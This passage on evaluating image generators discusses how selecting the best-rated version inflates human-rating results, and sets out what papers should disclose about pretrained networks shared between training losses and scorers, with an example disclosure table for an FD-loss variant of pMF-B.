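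Besides using preference predictors, developers can target human ratings directly by testing many versions with raters and publishing only the best version's result. Retesting that version with new raters and prompts removes the advantage of a lucky first result, but new raters who share the first group's habits may still overrate the same features.

### What a paper should disclose about shared components

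Readers can judge whether a scorer is independent only if they know which networks influenced the generator. A paper should name the exact version of every pretrained network used in its losses, discriminators, rewards, guidance, text encoders and image compression. It should also list networks that filtered the training data or helped to choose settings, checkpoints or outputs. It should give the same details for every scorer, including the encoder inside a larger model such as VQAScore.

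For the FD-loss version of pMF-B trained on three encoders, the disclosure could look like this:

| Networks | In the FD-loss | In comparing versions | In the reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, SigLIP2 So400m, MAE ViT-L/16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ConvNeXt-v2 Base, DINOv2 ViT-L/14, CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | Yes | Yes |

The table covers only the FD-loss stage. A complete disclosure would also list any networks used to train the original pMF-B, because their influence may remain.

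The paper should also state how many versions the developers compared and which score they used to choose between them. The developers should release the generated outputs too, as Stein and colleagues did. To compute the six-encoder average for earlier generators, Yang and colleagues had to produce 50,000 new images with each one. With released outputs, other researchers could apply a new scorer directly, even one built after the generator was trained.
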